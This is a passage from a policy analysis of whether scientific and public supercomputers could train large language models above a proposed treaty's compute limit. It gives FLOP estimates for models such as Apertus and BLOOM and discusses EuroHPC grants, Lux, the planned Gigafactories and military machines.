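| High-performance reactors that still need HEU | Laboratories whose main work is training AI models |

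Enrichment is the easiest of these to measure, using the ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed. The ratio is about 4 for Fugaku and LineShine, 15 for the H100, 56 for the B200 and 120 for Rubin. Nvidia's chips are therefore becoming less suitable for a conversion programme.

A chip with a low ratio can still be powerful for AI. By the earlier estimate of its 16-bit speed, AMD's MI430X has a ratio of only about 8, but each one would count as 2.3 H100s because it is very fast overall. A treaty would therefore have to limit a machine's total 16-bit speed as well as the ratio, just as nuclear inspectors care about the quantity of uranium as well as its enrichment.

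The equivalent of dense reactor fuel would be a chip with the MI430X's double precision and memory but without its AI circuits. The LX2 comes closest among current designs, but its matrix units also speed up AI work. The American reactor programme paid to develop a new fuel because no company would have developed it for such a small market. A scientific chip without AI features would face the same problem, since AI sales pay for most new chip designs.

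Supercomputers are in one respect easier to convert than reactors, because laboratories replace them about every five years and a government could apply a new rule to each new order. Reactors run for many decades, so operators had to find fuel that fitted their existing cores.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that LEU stays unsuitable for a bomb however long someone keeps it, unless they have an enrichment plant, which is large and hard to build. But a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one by running for longer or sharing the work with another slow computer. Better software can also make the same hardware faster, as Zhang and colleagues' tenfold improvement showed. The 20 percent enrichment limit for uranium has a basis in physics, but no ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed separates safe computers from unsafe ones.

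LineShine is also less energy-efficient, by an amount that depends on the work. The loss is modest for double-precision calculations. LineShine performs 52 billion a second per watt, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, compared with about 60 billion for El Capitan. The loss is much larger for AI training. Zhang and colleagues cite a run on 6,144 H100s that sustained 1.42 exaFLOP/s, nearly as much as their own run on 40,960 LX2s. Based on the chips' power ratings, LineShine used about six times as much electricity per operation. Treaty negotiators might welcome that penalty as a deterrent to forbidden training, but it would also affect scientists who train permitted models.

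The comparison with research reactors is hardest to apply to the scientists who use the machines. A physicist at a research reactor wants neutrons, whether or not they come from weapons-grade uranium. But many scientists now want to train neural networks, which conversion would slow down. According to Dongarra, even LineShine's climate model uses neural networks for some of its physics, which cut its computing by 62 percent.

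The loss would vary by field. Some scientific networks need 32-bit arithmetic, where LineShine is strong. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three networks that predict the forces between atoms, tested on LineShine and on a Chinese machine with 45,000 GPU-type accelerators. The largest network ran at 1.2 exaFLOP/s on LineShine and 1.0 on the accelerator machine, even though the accelerator machine has twice LineShine's 16-bit speed. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest network, which has about a billion parameters, and used the other two just for speed tests. By their operation counts, one pass through the full data with the largest network would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 11 hours on LineShine.

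Weather centres could also train their models on this hardware. If LX2s kept the efficiency they had in Zhang and colleagues' run, about 70 of them could train a model like GraphCast in four weeks, compared with the 32 AI chips DeepMind used. Protein researchers would have more trouble. Training a model as large as ESM3 would occupy nearly all of LineShine for eight days, and few laboratories could get that much time on a national machine.

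Like the operators of the most powerful reactors, laboratories that depend on large training runs would have good reason to refuse conversion. Japan is already moving in the opposite direction. Fugaku was the world's leading supercomputer without GPUs for years, but RIKEN plans to combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs in its successor.

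## Have scientific supercomputers trained large language models?

Many scientific supercomputers have trained large language models, and at least one of the training runs would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit. In 2025 a Swiss team used the Alps supercomputer for a training run of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the size at which the draft would ban training. The resulting model was still well behind the best of its time. Other public machines have mostly trained much smaller models, more because of shared access, staffing and data than because of their chips.

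### Six operations per parameter per token

The earlier estimate for Fugaku-LLM, the Japanese model trained on CPUs, used a rule that works for most language models:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Training also requires calculating how a change in each parameter would affect the error, which takes about four more. The resulting estimate of about six operations per parameter for each token is usually a little low because it leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

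BLOOM makes a good first example. An international group of researchers, BigScience, trained this multilingual model in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government funds. It has 176 billion parameters, and the training text was 366 billion tokens long:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that training the model took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100s and used 1.08 million hours of GPU time. At peak speed the chips could have done 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours. They averaged about 32 percent of that speed, for a total of roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run of that size would be legal but would need approval.

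BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, but by 2022 the leading models took more compute to train. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times as much as BLOOM's.

### A trillion parameters on Frontier

Oak Ridge has run a much larger model than BLOOM, though only for ten training steps. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, measured how fast Frontier could train a model with 1 trillion parameters and did not try to finish training it. The model ran at 32 percent of the chips' peak speed, compared with 36 percent for a model with 175 billion parameters and 38 percent for one with 22 billion. The largest test used only about 4 percent of the machine.

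Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of Frontier could sustain 32 percent of its peak, the run would last about ten months.

It is doubtful that Frontier could train the model. One copy needs at least 14 terabytes of memory, so Dash and colleagues spread each copy over 256 chips. To keep those chips busy, each copy processed 1,600 samples of text before every update to its parameters. Frontier has room for about 150 copies, which together would process a batch of almost 500 million tokens per update. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens. They expected that very large batches might make the error rise instead of fall. Smaller batches would avoid that but leave more of the chips idle.

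### Apertus on Alps

The Swiss model is called Apertus, and it comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained both on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger one, the rule gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put the total at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP after a more detailed count. The training run used between 2,048 and 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GH200 chips for about three months. With 4,096 chips, each processed 723 tokens a second, about a third of its peak speed. At that rate, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine days.

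The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, about 6 percent of what Alps's GH200s can supply in a year. A national laboratory could therefore exceed the MIRI limit while leaving most of its machine's time to other users.

### Other models from public machines

Several European groups have trained models on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, which all belong to EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership. The table applies the same rule to some of these models and to one that Intel trained on Aurora.

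| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Poro | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Minerva | Leonardo | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 8B | Alps | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
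| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |

Only Apertus 70B is above the draft's limit. All the others are above 10^22 FLOP and would need approval.

Newer European models are still in the same range. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a successor to EuroLLM-9B with 22.6 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Larger models may follow. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a method for training models entirely on synthetic text, acknowledges time on MareNostrum 5 from a EuroHPC scheme for extreme-scale projects. The title of the project that received the time includes the words "Powerful LLMs made in Europe".

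The Intel model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count in the formula. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, also tested a version with 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. They stopped after 100 billion tokens because they were testing the software. In a separate speed test, it ran at about 90 percent scaling efficiency on nearly a tenth of Aurora. Training that model on as much text as Apertus would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the draft's limit. (Argonne has its own project, AuroraGPT, to train models for scientists.)

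### How good were these models?

Apertus was the most ambitious of them, and its developers compared it with commercial models whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, for the versions trained to follow instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM-22B (preview) | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
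|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 38.0 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 75.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Common sense, many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus was well behind Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, open models released nine months to a year earlier, in late 2024. It was further behind the best closed models. By outside estimates, the biggest training runs of 2025 used about 75 times as much computing as Apertus. The newest closed models have no published estimates.

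However, less computing doesn't explain the gap with Llama 3.3, because Meta's model has as many parameters as Apertus and was trained on about as much text. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when it was released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Apertus. They set their limit in FLOP because inspectors can check it, but FLOP is a poor guide to a particular model's capabilities.

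Part of the explanation is that commercial developers now follow the main training with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that this improves mathematics and programming, and that they had not yet applied it to Apertus.

The training data probably mattered too. The Swiss team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages had been collected before the opt-out. About 40 percent of the text was in languages other than English, which must have lowered Apertus's scores on English tests somewhat. Both were deliberate choices, and a government that cared only about capability could choose differently.

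### Sharing a machine with everyone else

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong for the Swiss engineers. It contrasts commercial AI clusters, which do one kind of work, with academic machines that have to serve many sciences at once. On Alps, other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, and training speed varied from run to run until the team moved its data to flash storage.

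The Apertus project also affected other users of CSCS. Converting the text into tokens temporarily made the file system less available to them. A large web crawl from the centre looked enough like a denial-of-service attack to set off alarms at outside internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists with no connection to Apertus could have lost access to services they needed.

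Users of a public supercomputer also have to queue for time. CSCS extended the time limit for this project's jobs on Alps, but they still had to end within 48 hours, so each training job saved its progress and submitted the next one. CSCS set aside nodes for large jobs, with spares in case of failure, and temporarily gave the project more nodes so that it could meet its release date. A group without such priority could wait a long time between jobs.

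A project needs more computing than its final training run uses. The BLOOM team estimates that final training caused about 37 percent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and the rest came partly from test runs and evaluation. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, a team would need an allocation two or three times the size of its final run.

### Software and staff

Much of the work on Apertus was finding faults that appeared only when thousands of chips ran together. A Linux kernel bug kept crashing nodes. The kernel's developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. Another fault let cached files fill the GPUs' memory, and a third, in Nvidia's compiler, made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start. Network messages also got stuck behind other traffic.

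Training on machines without Nvidia chips takes extra work because most AI software is written for Nvidia hardware. Dash and colleagues had to translate parts of the standard training program for Frontier's AMD chips and get AMD's help with missing libraries. Intel's team wrote its own training library for Aurora.

People who can do this are scarce in public research, and few universities could assemble a group like the one that worked on Apertus. It had a core team of 17 and dozens of other contributors, and engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, helped CSCS find the faults.

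Each time someone overcomes these obstacles, they become easier for others to overcome. The network fix from Alps is now part of a public library that people can use on other machines. *MiniLingua* (2025), about a small model for European languages, thanks a colleague for sharing an AMD version of the training software that its developers needed on LUMI.

Researchers have also begun to work around the queues. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes software that trains one model at several computing centres and takes their queues into account when placing work. The experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three machines: Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. The machines had different makes of chip, Frontier's network cut off long-lived connections, and the researchers had only ordinary user accounts. The experiments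 are weak evidence about whether a large run could work this way, because the amount of data to exchange grows with the model. But they suggest that a limit applied to each machine separately could miss a run shared by several.

### How long would the largest machines need?

The next table assumes that a government gives one well-prepared team exclusive use of a whole machine, and that the team reaches 35 percent of peak speed. That figure is based on BLOOM and Apertus, which both averaged about 32 percent, and the Frontier tests, which reached 32 to 38 percent. The peak speeds for JUPITER, Alps, LUMI and Leonardo come from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

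| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44 | 18 hours | 75 days | 1.0 years |
| Aurora | 29 | 27 hours | 113 days | 1.6 years |
| JUPITER | 23 | 34 hours | 142 days | 1.9 years |
| Frontier | 15 | 2.3 days | 227 days | 3.1 years |
| Alps | 11 | 3.1 days | 311 days | 4.3 years |
| LUMI | 4.6 | 7.2 days | 2.0 years | 9.9 years |
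| Leonardo | 4.3 | 7.7 days | 2.1 years | 10.5 years |

(Aurora's peak here comes from *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Argonne weather model, which rates each GPU at 458 trillion 16-bit operations a second, little more than half the rating used earlier. With the higher rating, Aurora would be faster than El Capitan.)

El Capitan's times are close to the earlier estimates from its mixed-precision benchmark. LUMI and Leonardo would take about as long as LineShine to reach 10^24 FLOP.

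Real projects would take longer. At 35 percent of peak, the whole of Alps could have trained Apertus in three weeks, but the actual run took three months because the team had less than 40 percent of the chips and lost time to faults. Nobody has shown that a single training run can use all of El Capitan at 35 percent of peak. At a tenth of that speed, El Capitan would still finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take ten years instead of one.

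### Why train language models on public machines?

Public projects cover languages that bring companies little revenue. Apertus's training text includes 1,811 languages, and its developers tested it on translation to and from Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages. EuroLLM covers all 24 official languages of the European Union, including Maltese and Irish. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) presents Icelandic models with up to 1 billion parameters, from a project that had computing time on MareNostrum 5.

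Public projects can also release much more than companies usually do. Meta and Alibaba let people download their models but not the training data. The Swiss team published its code, its evaluation tests, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Outsiders can therefore check whether an answer repeats training text, or find out at what stage of training the model learned it.

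Some research requires control over a model's training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the training objective to make Apertus less likely to memorise text, and found that it rarely repeated passages word for word, even when they had appeared 128 times in the training data. They also added artificial text to the data for research on memorisation and data poisoning (planting text to corrupt a model). Safety researchers outside AI companies would lose a source of such experiments if public supercomputers could no longer train models of a useful size.

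The MIRI limit would still allow a good deal of this work. Apertus 8B and EuroLLM-22B each took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. Apertus 8B scores 52.7 on the multilingual common-sense test, compared with 55.3 for the 70-billion-parameter version, though it falls further behind on general knowledge and mathematics. A Swiss team could therefore have stayed within the limit and kept the 1,811 languages and the openness, with some loss of capability.

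### Are scientific machines safe because of who owns them?

Apertus is the strongest evidence that scientific supercomputers can train large language models. It was trained on Alps, which also runs Switzerland's weather forecasts, and the machine's owners needed no new chips to train a model above the limit. CSCS uses software to divide Alps between weather, simulation and AI, so its engineers can move a node from one group to another by relabeling and reconfiguring it. An official who approved chips for climate research could not tell from the hardware whether they would continue to be used for it.

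Public laboratories have had these machines for years and have never produced a frontier model, which is some reassurance about their present intentions and skills. But they have also had little reason to try while companies had far larger clusters. If a treaty stopped the companies, a government's scientific supercomputers would be among the largest machines it still controlled. A government that wanted to continue in secret could use them, and could hire engineers who no longer had frontier models to train.

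## What happens when public supercomputers serve commercial AI developers?

When a public supercomputer has commercial users, an exemption for the institution that runs it covers their work too. Such users are already common. Europe gives AI start-ups free time on machines it built for research, and in the United States AMD and its partners get half the hours on Oak Ridge's Lux. A single grant or purchase of time on these machines can be enough to train a model larger than the MIRI draft would allow. None comes close to the largest commercial training runs, but planned machines in both places could change that.

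### How EuroHPC came to serve start-ups

The EU and a group of European governments set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) in 2018 to pool their money for supercomputers. It was meant to serve mainly researchers, with a smaller role for industry. It has since deployed 12 machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

The European Commission first opened the EU's public supercomputers to what it called "ethical and responsible" AI start-ups, as IEU Monitoring reported. In mid-2024 the Council of the EU amended EuroHPC's regulation to add AI Factories to EuroHPC's tasks. An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre that also offers AI developers data, software, training and technical help. At the scheme's launch, EuroHPC JU (2024) listed start-ups, smaller companies and scientists as users, and training general-purpose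 AI models as one of the aims.

The first calls for AI Factories had a budget of €2 billion, half from the EU and half from member states, according to Science|Business' *EU launches €2B call for AI factories to support start-ups and researchers* (2024). The money was for new supercomputers and upgrades to old ones. There are now 19 AI Factories, and 13 smaller "Antennas" help companies use them.

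Commercial AI developers on public supercomputers often use the same chips as scientists. LUMI has the AMD MI250X, as Frontier does, Leonardo has A100s, MareNostrum 5 has H100s and JUPITER has GH200s. Some newer machines are designed for AI. AI:AT, for example, will belong to EuroHPC but stand at TU Wien, a university in Vienna (EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software* (2026)). If a start-up used it, the owner, the host and the developer would be three different organisations, and a treaty that exempted "universities" or "EuroHPC" would have to specify which of them counted.

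### Who gets time, and on what terms?

Companies can apply by three routes. Playground access grants beginners a small amount of computing time within two working days. Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval in four working days, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Large Scale access is for anything bigger and lasts up to a year. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, says all three routes are free for start-ups and small companies. Fast Lane applicants have to justify the computing they request, so the centre should have at least some idea of what they plan to run.

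The best-known commercial users came from a 2024 competition. Four companies each won 2 million GPU hours and €250,000, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*. Lingua Custodia works on language software for finance, Unbabel and Tilde on translation, and Textgain on detecting hate speech. A fifth company, Spain's Multiverse Computing, did not win but received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. Mistral, the French model developer, had taken part in an earlier pilot (AndroGuider's *Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours*, 2024).

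The winners had to train a model from scratch and either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings. These conditions ensure the public gets something back, but they don't limit the model's size or ability. An inspector would learn about an unwelcome model only when its developer published it.

EuroHPC became more ambitious in February 2026, when it advertised a Frontier AI Grand Challenge (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The winner would get up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year to train a model that outperforms the state of the art. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, EuroHPC would have to cancel a competition like this, regardless of whether a company or a university would win it.

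### What could these grants train?

OpenEuroLLM is a group of European universities, companies and computing centres that is building open language models. It announced an allocation of over 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), which is probably the largest single allocation to a named project.

What those hours could train depends on the chips. If they were divided equally among the four machines, the average chip would have a 16-bit peak of about 670 trillion FLOP/s. At 35 percent of peak, the rate assumed earlier for whole machines, the total would be

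10 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 6.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a quarter more compute than training Apertus took. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The table shows the same calculation for other grants.

| Grant | GPU hours | Chip | FLOP at 35% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
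| Largest Fast Lane grant, on H100s | 50,000 | H100 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Multiverse Computing | 800,000 | H100 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Each 2024 winner, on Leonardo | 2 million | A100 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Each 2024 winner, on LUMI | 2 million | MI250X | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| OpenEuroLLM, if all on Leonardo | 10 million | A100 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| OpenEuroLLM, if all on JUPITER | 10 million | GH200 | 12 × 10^24 |

Within four working days, a start-up could therefore get enough supercomputer time to pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI draft would require approval. The 2024 awards are all close to the 10^24 FLOP limit.

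These are upper limits for any one model. OpenEuroLLM's hours are spread over four machines, and not all of them would go into a final run. If only 37 percent did, a share inferred from the BLOOM team's emissions figures, that run would still use between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge would be on the same scale. JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo have a combined 16-bit peak of about 32 exaFLOP/s, and 2.5 percent of that for a year comes to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. EuroHPC's other machines would add a little. The biggest commercial runs of 2025 used more than 50 times as much, so despite its name, the competition probably offers too little computing to produce a frontier model.

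### Half of Lux

In the United States, companies help pay for public machines and get computing time in return. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. It calls for scientific foundation models trained on federal data, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to Tom's Hardware. The department has awarded $159 million to 12 projects in the programme's second phase, The Vanguard USA reported.

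Lux is the first machine built for the Genesis Mission. AMD and the Department of Energy invested in it, and Oak Ridge operates it. It supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs per node. Half of that time goes to Genesis work, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves the other half for paying users. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing, and offer some to its public or private partners. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD pays roughly what the hours cost Oak Ridge to provide.

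The paying users can keep their work proprietary, with no obligation like the one on Europe's prize-winners to publish. They must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six months. Oak Ridge's own example of how to spend them is a job on 3,200 GPUs for 18 days. That would be a large training run:

175,000 node-hours × 8 GPUs × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The smallest purchase on Lux could train a model with more than four times the compute the MIRI limit allows, and the job in the example would cross that limit in about four days. The half of Lux for paying users could perform 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is about five times OpenEuroLLM's allocation but less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run of 2025.

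Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory, may allow commercial use on a larger scale. They are also a public-private partnership, with Nvidia and Oracle, but the department did not announce a division of hours like the one for Lux. If companies got half of Solstice, they would have the equivalent of 125,000 H100s. That could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months, which would match the biggest training runs of 2025.

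Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is much smaller, with about 5,400 GH200s. It belongs to a national AI Research Resource that serves small companies as well as academics. The whole machine could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

### Europe's planned Gigafactories

Gigafactories would go further than AI Factories or Lux, because companies would own and run them. In January 2026 the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describes seven gigafactories in two sizes.

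| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents at first, at least | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents when complete, at least | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at first, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per site, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

Together they would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 600,000, compared with 160,000 in the six scientific machines counted earlier. A large Gigafactory could reach the MIRI limit in eight hours.

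The public money will buy computing time instead of paying for construction. The companies must raise the money to build each site, an estimated €4–5 billion. The EU will spend no more than 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that amount. If they only match it, public buyers will cover at most about a third of the equipment cost and a smaller share of the site's total cost. Commercial customers will pay for most of the rest.

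Those customers can include hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. A hyperscaler could take a block of a Gigafactory's capacity and resell it to its own customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this conflicts with the scheme's aim of making Europe less dependent on American technology companies. Having hyperscalers as customers would also make the sites hard to present as scientific facilities under a cap, because companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the buyers whose chip supply a cap would be meant to limit.

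No Gigafactory had a contract by the end of November 2026. EuroHPC JU extended its bid deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. It later gave medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). On 25 November, it gave large sites until 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The Commission hopes to choose the winners in early 2027, and they would have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating.

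Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments haven't agreed on. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews, reports that would-be bidders also doubt that enough companies want to rent computers to train their own models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay very regrettable but said that governments had asked for it (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). She pointed to the 77 proposals submitted when the Commission first asked for interest. Telecoms and cloud companies are behind several of the expected bids. Multiverse Computing, which received 800,000 free hours on MareNostrum 5 two years ago, has joined Spain's bid.

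The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Letters of intent are weak promises, but the Commission is trying to secure a supply for mostly commercial sites before any cap exists, and EU member states would probably ask for a treaty that honours that supply.

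### Why do the hosts want companies?

The Commission's main reason is that European start-ups can't afford the computing that American ones can. When it launched the AI Factories, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, described the supercomputers as one of Europe's biggest assets (EUbusiness). Europe had already paid for them, and its AI companies needed this kind of machine. The Gigafactory plan adds the concern that governments and large companies may not want sensitive data on computers subject to foreign law.

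The US Department of Energy (2025) said the partnership would let it build Lux "at record speeds". AMD's investment also spread the cost, and the company gets a large machine for testing its chips with real users. Oak Ridge advertises that no other system offers so many GPUs without a long-term commitment.

### Does science lose time?

Scientists have reason to object, because they lose every hour that a start-up uses. Europe's allocations to AI developers have been small so far. LUMI and Leonardo together have about 26,000 GPUs, enough to supply some 225 million GPU hours a year. The four winners' 8 million hours were 3.5 percent of that. OpenEuroLLM's 10 million hours are about 2 percent of a year's supply on its four machines, and many of the people using those hours are academics. These figures leave out smaller grants, so the total share for AI companies must be higher.

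Scientists may have reason to resent waiting longer than start-ups for time on EuroHPC's supercomputers. Slides from EU Space (2026) describe access routes that EuroHPC designed to prioritise start-ups and smaller companies, with as little paperwork as possible. On one of these routes, the Fast Lane, a start-up waits four working days for a decision. A scientist who wants time to test or develop a code applies by a monthly deadline and gets a decision two weeks later, so one who has just missed a deadline could wait about six weeks.

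The companies' share of Lux is far larger, but it's harder to say what science has lost. AMD's half is a loss to researchers if the department would otherwise have bought the whole machine, but not if it would have bought half a machine, or the same machine two years later. The department's emphasis on speed suggests that the second case is more likely.

The choice of hardware could also displace scientific work, though more slowly. Lux's 16-bit peak is about 32 times its double-precision peak, whereas the ratio for Frontier's chips is between 4 and 8. A laboratory that shares its next machine with an AI company will tend to choose chips that suit both, and a materials scientist may get less from that machine than from one of the same price built for simulation. Gigafactories would do little for that scientist, because the public share of their computing time is for building and using AI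 models. EuroHPC plans to take 40 to 50 percent of that share as ready-made AI services, mainly for government offices and small companies.

### What would an exemption cover?

If a production cap exempted Oak Ridge as an institution, Lux's 10,000 H100-equivalents would come from outside the cap, and AMD and its partners could use half of them. That alone is too small to matter much. Exempting everything under EuroHPC would matter more, because the exemption could cover Gigafactories with 600,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing those every five years would take 120,000 a year. If a treaty had cut world output to a tenth, that would be nearly 5 percent of the remaining output, compared with 1.3 percent for the six scientific machines.

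The institution may also know little about the final user. AMD can bring partners to Lux, and a hyperscaler in a Gigafactory would have its own customers. EuroHPC's specifications partly address this by requiring operators to screen end-users throughout the site, including those who come through a hyperscaler, and a public body will monitor what types of user have access. The screening would show who was using the chips, but its purpose is to protect European security, so a European company that posed no security risk could pass it and then train a model using 10^25 FLOP.

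A treaty that also limited training runs would still forbid that model, since an exemption from a production cap only affects who gets chips. Commercial developers' use of public supercomputers would be a much bigger problem under a cap alone, like the one in the Pause Button paper, which relies on scarce chips to hold AI companies back. Negotiators could exempt only the hours that scientists use, but that would be awkward for projects like OpenEuroLLM, in which companies and universities work on the same model.

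A cap would also encourage more deals like Lux. If rising prices left a laboratory able to afford only a tenth of the machine it had planned, a company with plenty of money but no quota could offer to pay for the rest in return for half the hours. The laboratory would get five times as much computing as it could buy alone, and the company would get to use chips that the cap was supposed to deny it.

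## Which scientific machines also serve the military?

El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer on the TOP500, exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States says that seven Chinese national supercomputing centres also do military work, and it has restricted their access to American technology, some since 2015 and the others since 2021. One of those centres now has the fastest machine in the world, built with Chinese processors. Negotiators of an agreement that exempted scientific computers would have to decide how to treat machines like these, which do both scientific and military work and whose owners are the least willing to admit inspectors.

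### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

As nuclear weapons age, their plutonium decays, and the explosives and plastics around it slowly break down. Until September 1992, American designers could check whether a weapon still worked by exploding one underground in Nevada. By then the country had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests.

The stockpile stewardship programme replaced US nuclear tests when they stopped. Its staff take old weapons apart to inspect them, run laboratory experiments, and simulate explosions. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories do most of this work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. Each year their directors report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

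A weapons code simulates a nuclear explosion in stages. Ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core, a chain reaction starts, and its energy sets off a second, larger stage. Physicists check the code against records of past nuclear tests and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A symmetrical weapon would be fairly easy to simulate, but a crack or an unevenly aged part breaks the symmetry. The code then has to work in three dimensions, where halving the width of its grid boxes takes about 16 times as much computing. Designers also repeat each simulation with slightly different inputs to find out how uncertain the result is.

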